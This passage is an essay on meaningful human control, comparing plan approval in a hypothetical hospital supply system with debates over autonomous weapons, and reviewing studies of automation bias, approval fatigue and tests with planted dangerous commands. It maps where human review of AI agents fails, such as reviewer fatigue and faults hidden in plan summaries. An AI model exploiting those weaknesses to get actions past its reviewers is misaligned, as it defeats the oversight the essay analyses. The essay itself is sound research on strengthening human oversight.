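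Approval could even widen the active responsibility gap. It gives the reviewer a clear duty, which she and her colleagues have 12 chances a day to carry out. But the supplier's engineer did less about the weakness because he knew a person would approve every plan. If everyone who builds or maintains the system reasons the same way, they will all be less motivated to prevent harm, and the reviewer cannot do all their work in six minutes.

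*Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, a survey of the debate, divides philosophers into those who doubt that these gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who think them serious. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI to bridges. A bridge sometimes collapses even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable. But they reply that people still disagree about what precautions are reasonable for AI, and that engineers who set the standard alone may excuse failures that the public would not. For example, a supplier might consider a high error rate for rare medicines reasonable because it affects few orders.

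Another proposal is for people to fill the gaps voluntarily. Nyholm and Lang, discussing medical AI whose workings nobody can see, suggest that those involved should take on some moral responsibility for harms that are not strictly their fault. The reviewer and the supplier could apologise to the patient and help put things right, which would be better than blaming each other. But this only helps the patient after the harm. Tracing requires someone to have understood the system beforehand, and a reviewer who volunteers to answer for the forecaster still doesn't know what is wrong with it.

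### Does a person have to decide near the time of each action?

The problem so far has been that the reviewer approves things she does not understand. On a stricter view, she also approves too many actions, too early.

The legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Killing*, argues that a human being must make the decision to kill "at or very near the time of the lethal impact". She argues that killing is lawful only when it is necessary, and that judging this takes a conscience. It also takes someone whom others can hold accountable, and they cannot hold a machine accountable. In her view, a person who programmed a weapon months earlier has no meaningful part in the decision. She is even uneasy about intercontinental missiles, because a person decides to launch them but nobody can abort the strike during the many minutes of flight. She leaves it to treaty negotiators to set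 how much time may pass between decision and impact, and she would arguably allow defensive systems more automation.

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, defends a similar rule. He argues that people have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has judged it legitimate "in each and every case", in a considered and informed decision. Clicking Approve without real judgement would therefore not satisfy him. Plan approval also falls short because the reviewer makes one decision for 60 actions, on average an hour before they happen. However, Asaro and O'Connell are writing about killing, and do not suggest that every order for bandages needs its own decision.

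Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, thinks this side of the debate concentrates too much on the weapon. NATO chooses and attacks targets in six phases: staff analyse the commander's goals; select and check targets; compare the available weapons; assign them; plan and carry out the mission; and assess the results. People apply legal and military limits throughout, so Roorda believes they can remain in control even if a weapon later finds its target on its own. Merel Ekelhof likewise observes in an ICRC blog post, *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), that people debating the issue usually consider only the operator and the weapon while it is in use.

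For Roorda, the most important moment is when people lose the ability to influence the direct effects. For a sniper, this is the pull of the trigger. For a cruise missile that can take new instructions in flight, it is when reprogramming is no longer feasible. For a weapon that searches an area for tanks on its own, it is the launch. In the hospital example, it is when the reviewer accepts the plan, because she cannot stop it afterwards. Roorda lists five things that the person deciding at this point must know about.

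| What the person must know about | The reviewer at two in the morning |
|---|---|
| The present situation | Knows part of it, from the summary and experience |
| How the system will work and what effects it will have | Mostly doesn't know |
| What may change before the effects occur | Can make only general guesses |
| How accurate the information is | Doesn't know |
| The rules and aims that apply | Knows |

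Roorda thinks that someone who is not convinced the effects will be acceptable should postpone or cancel the decision. Planners can also reduce the uncertainty with limits much like those the ICRC asks for. He notes the paradox that commanders may restrict a sophisticated weapon more than a simple one, because they understand less about how it will respond. The hospital group should perhaps also set tighter limits when it replaces a simple reordering rule with a forecaster that is better on average but harder to predict.

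Roorda's argument supports plan approval less than it first appears to. In NATO's procedure, people do the planning that prepares the commander to decide, whereas in an orchestrated system the orchestrator does most of that planning and a person sees a summary of the result. Roorda called machines taking over the whole targeting process, from setting goals to deciding on a launch, "very disturbing", though he considered it unrealistic. The hospital group's managers still set the goals and its reviewers still accept the plans, but software does much of the work in between.

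Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) disagree that control during planning is enough. They argue that it does not help much with targets that appear unexpectedly and can leave a weapon unrestrained after deployment, possibly among civilians. Roorda has a partial answer, since his list of safeguards includes limiting missions in which such targets arise. Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject the opposite extreme of a single strict rule for every autonomous weapon and every use.

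Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly agree with both sides of the dispute. They agree with Roorda that a person can control something from a distance and well in advance, and that legal roles help settle who is responsible. But they argue that existing procedures are not enough, because a commander can follow them and still not understand the weapon. They also agree with critics such as Asaro that the robotic weapons of 2018 would be out of control if they started attacks unsupervised on a confused battlefield. They still allow that a future weapon might not need a separate decision shortly before each attack, if the right people understood it, accepted responsibility for it and used it only for suitable operations.

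On this view, plan approval may be neither sufficient nor necessary for control. It was not sufficient in the case of the missing vials, where reviewers accepted every plan but nobody satisfied the tracing condition.

Having a person approve the plans may not be necessary either. Suppose the hospital group makes its chief pharmacist responsible for the whole system. She tests the forecaster on past records, including those for rarely used medicines. She limits what each service may order or move, learns of every update before it takes effect, and can suspend the system at any time. She also accepts that patients and colleagues may blame her if it fails. The system then runs without anyone approving its plans. If a hospital runs short because of a risk she knew about and decided to take, the outcome can fairly be traced to her.

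The chief pharmacist's job would be demanding, because she would have to understand how five pieces of software work together and keep up with changes to all of them. Someone equally well prepared would have to take over when she was ill or asleep. O'Connell would reject a similar arrangement for killing, however good the preparation. For a supply of medicines, though, the chief pharmacist could well have more control than a reviewer who approves a new plan every two hours and does not know about the update.

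## Do reviewers exercise the judgement the doctrine assumes?

The hospital group's reviewers have so far been attentive and competent, and approval fell short because of what they could not see, stop or understand. Real reviewers also get tired, hurry, and learn to expect good plans. Any of them could then become the person Article 36 warned about, who presses a button because a computer indicates that they should.

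Several studies have measured how well people review a machine's proposals. The most useful include proposals the researchers know to be wrong.

### Plans that look fine

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the experiment closest to plan approval. The researchers recruited 347 people online, and analysed 248 after attention checks and other exclusions. Participants worked with an AI assistant on six everyday tasks, such as repaying a credit card, setting alarms and booking flights. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. Three of the six plans had faults. About half the participants could edit the plans, about half could correct the assistant's actions as it worked, and some could do both. The researchers asked all participants whether they trusted each plan to produce the correct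 outcome.

Averaged across the published results, the 127 participants who could not edit the plans trusted them 87% of the time, whether the plans were sound or faulty. He et al. suspect that the plans misled people because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

Letting people edit the plans improved one of the three faulty ones. This plan, for exchanging currency, put two transactions into a single step, although the assistant could carry out only one action per step. It never worked unedited, but it worked 10% to 13% of the time when people could edit it. Editing did not improve the other two faulty plans, and it made the three sound plans slightly worse on average.

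People were probably less gullible than these results suggest. The researchers rated the credit card plan as faulty, but it produced the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency plan is a cleaner test, and only 11% to 20% of participants who could not edit it distrusted it. Participants also had little at stake beyond a five-pence bonus for each good plan or correct result. Those who could not edit a plan also could not reject it, so their trust is only a proxy for approval. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be just as hard to spot.

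In the travel task, by contrast, the plan was sound, and 81% of those who could not edit it rightly said they trusted it. But the assistant then tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request. The trip came out right only 6% of the time when nobody could intervene, and 23% of the time when people could correct actions as they happened. People could not have caught the error by reading the plan carefully, because the assistant made it afterwards.

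Newer research on multi-agent systems has not established how often reviewers miss faults. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) studied 13 volunteers at an American industry research lab, who worked through four tasks in sessions of 70 to 171 minutes. All used language models at least daily, and most said they habitually checked the output. The sample is too small and experienced for a hospital group to learn much from it about how often its night staff would miss faults.

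### How often users say yes

AI companies have far more data, though mostly about single actions. According to Anthropic's August 2026 figures, users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% and attributed it to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Once an automatic alternative existed, the people still approving by hand may have been a different group with different work, so the rise does not show that users became more careless.

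Many users also limit the requests they see. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for requests to run commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

As users gain experience with an AI agent, they seem to move from approving its actions beforehand to watching and stepping in. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a study of millions of interactions that Anthropic published in February 2026. According to Blockchain News, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

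That need not mean they trusted the agent more. The product required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the change may come from people finding the setting they already wanted, as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026) acknowledges.

### What an acceptance rate can show

Most commands a coding agent proposes are routine, and a careful user would accept those, so the 97% acceptance rate doesn't prove that nobody is looking. Suppose the hospital group's planner writes 1,000 plans, about 12 weeks' worth, and 50 of them contain a serious fault that is visible in the summary. If one reviewer rejects exactly those 50 and another rejects 50 at random to look diligent, both have an approval rate of 95%.

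| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Plans rejected | 50 | 50 |
| Faulty plans caught | 50 | 2 or 3 |
| Sound plans rejected | 0 | 47 or 48 |
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 95% |

Reviewers who accept 97% of plans can have caught faults in at most 3% of them. If an audit found faults in 10% of the plans, the reviewers must have missed at least seven of every ten faulty plans. Without an audit, nobody can tell whether a 97% acceptance rate is too high.

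Rejections are ambiguous too, because a programmer may turn down a plan that is dangerous or one that is safe but less neat than an approach she has thought of. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, which is decent evidence that they do not accept plans by reflex, but it does not show how many bad plans they approve.

### Planting a fault

We can test reviewers' judgement by showing them a proposal known to be bad and seeing who objects. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who used a coding agent in an environment set up for the study. They knew somebody was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

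The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of those that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. It missed only six of the 143 that people refused, so using both on every command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic published these numbers to justify making the automatic check the default, and the test conditions may have made people look like worse reviewers than they are. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. The fall from 17% to 5% is a worrying sign of fatigue, but it may also reflect that testers who click quickly are more likely to reach their fiftieth request. The testers were also reviewing single commands, and people evidently push back more on plans.

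The hospital group could run the same kind of test on its own reviewers. The software would occasionally show a reviewer a faulty plan, such as one that cancels a hospital's entire insulin order, and record the decision. The planted plan would never run, and the real one would follow immediately. The group would also have to count how many sound plans reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every fault.

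Testing how often reviewers reject bad plans and how often they accept good ones comes close to measuring whether the system responds to reasons, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require. The two percentages correspond to Nozick's two conditions. An acceptance rate covers only the plans that the planner happened to write.

Some of the planted faults should be invisible in the summary, such as a transfer of packs that the donor hospital has reserved for surgery. Reviewers can catch these only by luck or outside knowledge. If they catch most of the visible faults but none of the hidden ones, the group should change the screen. If they also miss the visible faults, the problem is in the reviewing, perhaps because of the hours or the workload.

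A hospital group would need several months to measure its catch rate reliably. The margin of error for a percentage *p* measured on *n* planted faults is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). In the worst case, where *p* is 50%, the group would need 96 faults to know its catch rate within ten percentage points. Planting one faulty plan for every 20 real ones would give about 18 a month, so the test would take more than five months. It would add less than two hours of reviewing a month.

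### Friend or enemy?

Studies of military decisions have used the same method for longer. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using features such as the shape of the tail. In most rounds they then got advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

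In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the rate depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. It was about 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. The percentages include changes made whether or not the advice was right, so they measure the advice's influence more than people's errors.

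In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked directly at errors. They gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the original survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They analysed the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%, counting trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimate that cadets followed it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%.

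The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the study cannot prove it. The cadets volunteered, knew more about AI, and took the test three years after the civilians. They were also much better at recognising aircraft, with 77% correct in the practice rounds compared with 52% for the civilians, which is barely above chance. The original difference still remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background.

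Even the civilians were far better at resisting wrong advice than participants in the study by He and colleagues were at distrusting faulty plans. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. One notable difference is that people identifying aircraft had to give their own answer before they saw the machine's, while a reviewer who is handed a finished plan has no answer of her own to compare with it.

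But part of that resistance was probably stubbornness, because both groups rejected even correct advice in about 45% of trials. Rejecting correct advice can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues recount that in 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. For the hospital group, a reviewer who keeps refusing sound transfers also endangers patients.

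The experiment could not test whether people act when the machine gives no advice. In the hospital example, this happens when the monitor misses a shortage, so the planner proposes nothing.

### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known report of cursory review in war concerns Lavender, an AI-based system that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. He reported that early in the war, officers had sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists of suspected militants without having to examine the underlying intelligence. In an excerpt published in Longreads' *Lavender the AI machine directing Israels bombing spree in Gaza* (2024), a source said officers normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure it was male. Another user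 of the system, quoted in The Guardian's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, handled dozens of targets a day at that pace and claimed to have "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The Israeli army (IDF) rejected this. In its reply to The Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of confirmed militants eligible for attack. It said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of the civilian harm expected from each strike.

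Abraham's six sources are anonymous. A legal commentary, Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), finds their account partly compatible with the army's. This is plausible because the army mostly described what its rules require, while the officers described what they did. Kahn and colleagues are more sceptical. Citing later reporting in The Washington Post, they think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence in a target that commanders had chosen to require.

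If they are right, the commanders who set that threshold made the most important decision, much as whoever defined "spare" stock did in the hospital group. If the officers are right, people approved killings without exercising the judgement that Article 36 and the ICRC demand. The public evidence does not settle which account is closer to the truth, or how common 20-second reviews were.

### Six seconds per action

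When machines make proposals faster, people have less time to judge each one. The Israeli army turned to another tool, the Gospel, because it could quickly generate hundreds of additional targets, according to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the NZ Herald. The hospital group's planner also leaves its reviewers little time, although they are not choosing whom to kill. A reviewer has six minutes for about 60 actions, or about six seconds each, which is less than a third of the time the officers reportedly gave each target.

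| Time per action | Time per plan of 60 actions | Time per day for 12 plans |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 6 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 20 seconds | 20 minutes | 4 hours |
| 2 minutes | 2 hours | 24 hours |

Checking a transfer properly, by looking up the donor hospital's stock and what it has reserved, probably takes about two minutes. Checking all 60 actions in a plan that way would take two hours, until the next plan arrived, so one person would be busy around the clock. In her six minutes, a reviewer could check three actions. If one action in the plan is harmful and nothing on the screen marks it out, she has a one in 20 chance of checking it, however conscientious she is.

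The reviewer can be useful without checking every action. She can spot a cancelled insulin order in the summary in a few seconds, and most routine bandage orders need no checking. But if a hospital group says a person reviews all 720 actions a day, that review consists of 72 minutes of reading, or six seconds per action.

### What helps people review well

By the same arithmetic, the reviewer could check the three riskiest actions in each plan if the screen picked them out. She would then depend on the software to rank risks correctly, which the group could test by planting faults and checking whether the software flags them.

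Asking reviewers for fewer, weightier decisions probably helps. That fits Anthropic's findings that the catch rate fell after 50 requests and that users were more willing to refuse plans than single actions. A hospital reviewer who sees four plans in an eight-hour shift would need more than 12 shifts to reach 50 requests. Despite its own results, Anthropic recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

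Some evidence suggests that better displays help. In the experiment with wolves and huskies, students who saw what the bad classifier had relied on were much less likely to trust it. He and colleagues propose, but have not tested, showing the assistant's expected action beside each step of the plan, which for the hospital group would put the names of the donor hospitals next to step three. Some of their participants already found the plans too detailed, and editing plans and correcting actions made the work more demanding and left people less confident. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the designs that work best get people to check the machine's output for themselves, while explanations that are too simple or too taxing can increase misplaced trust.

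Training may determine whether people can use the information on a display. In the aircraft experiment, some advice came with a note that its source had been extensively tested, and some with a note that testing was still under way. The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the source was well tested and 4.6% of the time when it was still being tested. The civilians treated the two almost alike. A note on the hospital screen that the forecaster was replaced on Tuesday might therefore make a trained reviewer more careful but have little effect on an untrained one.

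*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) also concludes, from case studies of Tesla's Autopilot, airliners, and air defence in the US Army and Navy, that training, design and organisational processes can reduce over-reliance. Diplomats have accepted that the problem exists. In May 2025, a provisional text from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias.

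Improving the planner could make reviewers worse at catching its faults. A review of earlier research, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more errors of over-reliance when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the hospital group's planner improved until only one plan in 1,000 had a serious fault, such a fault would occur about every 12 weeks, and a reviewer who worked a third of the shifts would see one about every eight months. Planted faults would give her some practice in between.

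## Does a doctrine made for weapons hold where no force is used?

Training reviewers and testing them with planted faults costs money. The hospital group's managers might ask why they should spend it to meet a standard that campaigners and philosophers worked out for weapons. Their system can harm patients, but it does not attack anyone, and the law of armed conflict does not apply to it.

### What the law of war supplies

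Article 36 and the ICRC could build on international humanitarian law, which already defined an attack and placed duties on the people who plan or decide on one. For civilian software, no treaty defines a plan, lists what a reviewer must check in it, or makes the reviewer, rather than the supplier or the IT manager, responsible for checking it.

How much this matters depends on why people want human control. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a primer for an American think tank, identifies two schools of thought. One treats human control as a way to ensure that weapons comply with the existing law of war. The other treats it as an extra requirement, so a weapon without it should be illegal even if it could obey every existing rule.

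If human control only serves the law of war, the doctrine does not carry over to a hospital. It carries over more easily if control is a requirement beyond that law, because the worries behind this view are not all about war. Its supporters fear that nobody will be accountable when a weapon fails, that people will hand moral judgements to machines, and that one malfunction could lead to many wrongful strikes, though only the strikes themselves are specific to weapons.

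A requirement written for weapons can become empty when its wording is reused where the laws of war don't apply. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that operators must make informed, conscious decisions, have enough information to ensure their action is lawful, and have effective control through good design, testing and training. The information requirement is demanding in war, because an attack can easily be unlawful. But a hospital group can presumably move stock between its own hospitals as it likes, so a reviewer could be sure a transfer was lawful while knowing nothing about the patients at either hospital. The group would have to replace "lawful" with a standard of its own, such as "safe for the patients at both hospitals".

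### What changes when nobody is a target

Part of the case against autonomous weapons concerns the dignity of the people they kill. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, draw on the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that even in war an attacker must acknowledge the enemy as a person. When a machine launches the attack, nobody has decided whether that person should live or die. Susanne Burri disagrees, arguing that a robot following its program shows no more disrespect than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that her comparison reduces killing to checking whether a target is legitimate and leaves out the value of the life.

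Whoever is right, the argument does not apply to an order for bandages, because software does not wrong anyone merely by choosing the supplier. It may apply to a few decisions in a hospital. If patients on two wards need the last vials of a drug and the transfer service sends the vials to one ward, the patient on the other can also complain that no person made the decision. That is a further reason to leave such choices to a clinician, but not a reason to have a person approve everything else in the plan.

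People can also undo much of what software does, so judging every action beforehand matters less. The hospital group can cancel an order or send packs back if somebody notices in time. The 60 actions are evenly spread over the two hours between reviews. If suppliers accept cancellations for two hours, the reviewer can reverse all 60 at the next review, but if they accept them for 30 minutes, she can reverse only the last 15.

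Some actions are easy to reverse on a computer but not in the world. A hospital can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it cannot make a stranger forget a patient's records.

Strict control can also remove the benefit of automation. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof writes that cyber operations happen too fast for people to approve each one, and she calls requiring such approval "a dangerous impediment". She also points out that a bomber with a pilot on board may seem to offer more human control than a precision-guided weapon, but the guided weapon often puts both the attacker's forces and nearby civilians at less risk. She would therefore reject any definition of meaningful human control that puts control ahead of the safety of soldiers and civilians.

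A hospital group could adopt a similar floor, under which no approval rule may leave patients less safe than they would be without it. Without approval, the planner could revise the plan whenever the monitor reported a shortage. With reviews every two hours, a shortage that appears at a random moment lasts an hour on average before anyone considers a remedy. That delay is harmless for bandages but may not be for a drug that intensive care is about to run out of.

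It can be hard to tell which arrangement is safer. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that a machine may outperform people overall and still make mistakes that a person would easily avoid. In tests, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. In Anthropic's experiment, people likewise refused six dangerous commands that the automatic check missed. A few extra catches may justify a delay if each one prevents a death, but not if they only prevent minor problems such as a surplus of bandages.

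### Harm and responsibility without force

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list three ethical objections to autonomous weapons: robots cannot yet make the distinctions that the law of war requires, it is wrong in principle for a machine to control whether a person lives or dies, and there may be nobody to hold responsible after a war crime or an accident. The third objection applies even where no force is used, as when the missing vials for the bleeding disorder left a responsibility gap.

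Kozlovski describes the theory as "domain neutral" and lists researchers who have applied it to surgical robots, medical diagnosis, smart homes and self-driving cars. Their work shows that the theory can be used outside war, but not that its conclusions there are correct. He adds that the theory is neutral on whether responsibility gaps exist. Someone who doubts that these gaps exist can still want clear lines of responsibility and people able to act on them.

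Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also argue from the seriousness of the harm. They think human control is worth protecting wherever basic rights such as life, physical integrity, freedom and privacy are at stake. They say transport accidents, healthcare and the misuse of personal data can affect people's lives as much as military operations do. So can a payment that sends a family's savings to a fraudster, or a command that cuts off a town's electricity. But this argument doesn't justify strict control over software that can do nothing worse than format a spreadsheet badly.

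They use self-driving cars to show that the tracking condition stays the same across settings, while the reasons a machine must track change. A car should follow all the traffic rules that public authorities set and some of the unwritten conventions that drivers rely on, but possibly not one driver's personal version of them. It can be under meaningful human control even if it could not comply with the law of armed conflict or the norms between carers and patients, because those are not relevant on the road.

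The tracing condition also applies to the people who use the machine. Designers of a car with assisted cruise control have to decide which tasks to leave to the driver. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want social and psychological research into whether drivers are able and motivated to do those tasks in practice, and new training and licensing if they are not. Testing hospital reviewers with planted faults is research of this kind.

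The lack of a legal framework is a bigger problem here. A car's designers can start from the traffic code, and a weapon's designers from the law of war, but the hospital group has no equivalent list of reasons for moving antibiotics from one ward to another. Kozlovski notes that the theory uses "reasons" to cover goals, plans, norms, intentions and values, and that each system needs some way to narrow these down. For example, rain is a reason for a car to slow down, but not for software to recommend a different career. Somebody has to write the list for a hospital group, and their choices will decide much of what "control" means there.

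People who study medical AI are still working this out. In their commentary *Outgrowing the infancy?*, Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023) compare meaningful human control in health to a small child whose steps are becoming steadier. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (2026) argues that control suffers when patients and clinicians have too little say in medical discussion. On that view, the planner's designers should not write the list alone, because a pharmacist at a small clinic, or a patient with a rare disease, may know of reasons the designers would not think of.

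### Doubts about the concept even for weapons

Applying the doctrine where no force is used makes little sense if it fails for weapons. Horowitz and Scharre warn that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become a pleasant catchphrase that only shifts the argument to what "meaningful" means. They also think some definitions are too strict. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to quickly suspend or abort the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have fought without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. A definition that most past weapons fail cannot identify what is new about autonomous ones.

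This is a good objection to demanding perfect knowledge, but existing practice can also be a poor guide. *Meaning-less Human Control* draws on a catalogue of 28 air defence systems and a detailed analysis of four that were involved in failures to argue that the way armies use such systems has made a reduced role for human operators seem normal and acceptable. Horowitz and Scharre themselves mention that the American Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft early in the Iraq War in 2003, killing the pilots.

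The catapult example does not excuse the hospital group from providing a way to stop its system, since this is usually feasible for software, even though it is impossible for a thrown rock. Some requirements that are too strict for war may be fairly easy to meet outside it.

Crootof doubts that the agreed wording settles much. She imagines three states that all support meaningful human control. State X thinks an informed person must approve each possible action, State Y thinks a person must be able to oversee and veto what the weapon does, and State Z thinks the original programming is control enough. The hospital group's plan approval would not satisfy State X, because the reviewer approves 60 actions at once. Nor would it satisfy State Y, because the reviewer cannot veto anything between reviews. It would satisfy State Z, which would not require a reviewer at all.

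Crootof nevertheless sees advantages in the vagueness. States can often agree on a broad principle, such as a right to life, and settle what it requires later. The existing ban on weapons that are indiscriminate "by nature" clearly rules out some weapons and leaves room for good-faith disagreement about others. This defence depends on states interpreting the phrase together over many years. Vagueness is less useful in marketing, where a company can describe its software as being under meaningful human control and use State Z's meaning while its customers assume State X's.

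Amoroso and Tamburrini answer the charge of vagueness by deriving the content of control from the reasons for wanting it. People must be able to prevent a malfunctioning weapon from harming civilians, somebody must be open to criminal responsibility, and moral agents must make the decisions that affect people's lives. How much control this takes varies with the weapon's task, its surroundings and its abilities. They adapt a scale with five levels:

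1. A person selects the targets and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects targets and a person must approve them before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets under the supervision of a person who can override it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets with no further human involvement.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would require one of the top two levels by default, and allow levels three and four only as exceptions that states had agreed on. Plan approval most resembles level three, which they would accept for targets people had already chosen during planning, or in places without civilians, such as a desert or the high seas. So even for weapons, they think approval is enough only in some settings.

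Crootof also doubts that control would solve the problem of accountability. A well-informed commander might deploy a well-tested weapon that still does something terrible and unexpected. She argues that if nobody acted wilfully, nobody is guilty under international criminal law, even if it is clear who was in control. She proposes "war torts", a system of international liability that would compensate victims. Amoroso and Tamburrini object to treating compensation as a substitute for punishing individuals, because criminal trials also declare that an act was wrong. Outside war, a hospital can often compensate a patient without anyone having committed a crime, but the compensation does not identify anyone who could have prevented the harm.

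Merel Ekelhof argues that people who use the concept look for control in the wrong place. Her ICRC blog post describes a routine mission in which an F-16 pilot bombs a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm and a weapons recommendation. Other people have already checked and approved the target. The pilot flies to where the satellite-guided bombs can reach it, the bomb's computer indicates when to release them, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot probably never sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence or analyse the law.

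The pilot may look like the button-presser Article 36 warned about. Ekelhof thinks one could argue either way, but finds it more useful to ask how the whole military organisation controls its critical decisions. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* agrees that looking only at the operator is a mistake. It argues that after a strike that kills six noncombatants, people should also ask about the weapon's designers and the planner who authorised its use in that area.

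This counts against a narrow version of the concept more than against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's, which already includes designers, institutions and rules. They would add that dividing control among several people is not enough, because at least one person must both understand the system and accept responsibility for it. The hospital group should be careful about comparing its reviewer to the pilot, who can rely on intelligence staff and lawyers who examined that target. Nobody has examined the transfers before the reviewer sees the plan.

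Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that people can control AI weapons in various ways, and that policies need a careful taxonomy of them to be useful in practice. According to PRIO, the Norwegian peace research institute where she works, this taxonomy should cover the purposes of human involvement as well as its types and targets.

The purposes of human control can conflict. If the hospital group wants a person to catch errors, it should put her where she catches the most, and do without her if she catches none. If it wants somebody to answer for the results, she needs to understand the system but may not have to see each plan. If it wants a person to decide which patient gets the last vials, she has to make that choice herself, even if software would choose equally well.

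### What each requirement rests on

The hospital group can therefore decide which requirements to adopt by asking what each one is for. Some rest on the law of war, because they make no sense without soldiers, civilians and military targets. Others matter only when a mistake could do serious harm. The rest apply even to small harms, because people can still fairly ask who was responsible and why the harm happened.

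| What the requirement rests on | Main requirements | Hospital supply system | System that only drafts documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law of war | A legal judgement for each attack; only military targets; civilian harm weighed against military advantage | Not bound | Not bound |
| The gravity of harm | Predictable and reliable technology; limits on area, duration and scale; supervision and a way to stop in time | Bound, most strictly where people cannot undo the harm | Hardly bound until someone acts on a document |
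| Responsibility as such | Accurate information for whoever decides; tracking and tracing; accountability | Bound | Bound, but less demandingly |

Some requirements have more than one basis. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people draws on the law and on the gravity of killing, while others would defend it on grounds of dignity. In Article 36's demand for timely human judgement, the rule that each attack needs its own judgement comes from the law of war, but the idea that someone should think before a machine does grave harm has a different source.

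The doctrine does not require the hospital group to have a person review a plan 12 times a day. The gravity of harm is a reason for a person to review any cancellation of a hospital's entire insulin order, but a weak reason for her to review a routine order for bandages. Responsibility is a reason for someone to understand how the forecaster, the planner and the transfer service work together, whether or not she approves their plans.

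Suppose the group also has a system that drafts minutes and letters and saves them in a folder, but cannot send them. This system hardly needs a time limit or an emergency stop, because a draft does nothing until someone uses it. The person who signs a letter is still responsible for it, so she needs to be able to check what it says. She can usually take as long as she needs, because no new plan is due in two hours.

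The harm can become grave without any change to the software. If a drafted discharge letter gives ten times the right dose and a doctor signs it without reading it, the patient may take that dose at home. For such letters, the hospital has to treat signing as the dangerous action and make sure that doctors check the dose. If the hospital later lets the system send letters by itself, it will need limits, supervision and a way to stop letters from going out.

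## What would have to be added to approval?

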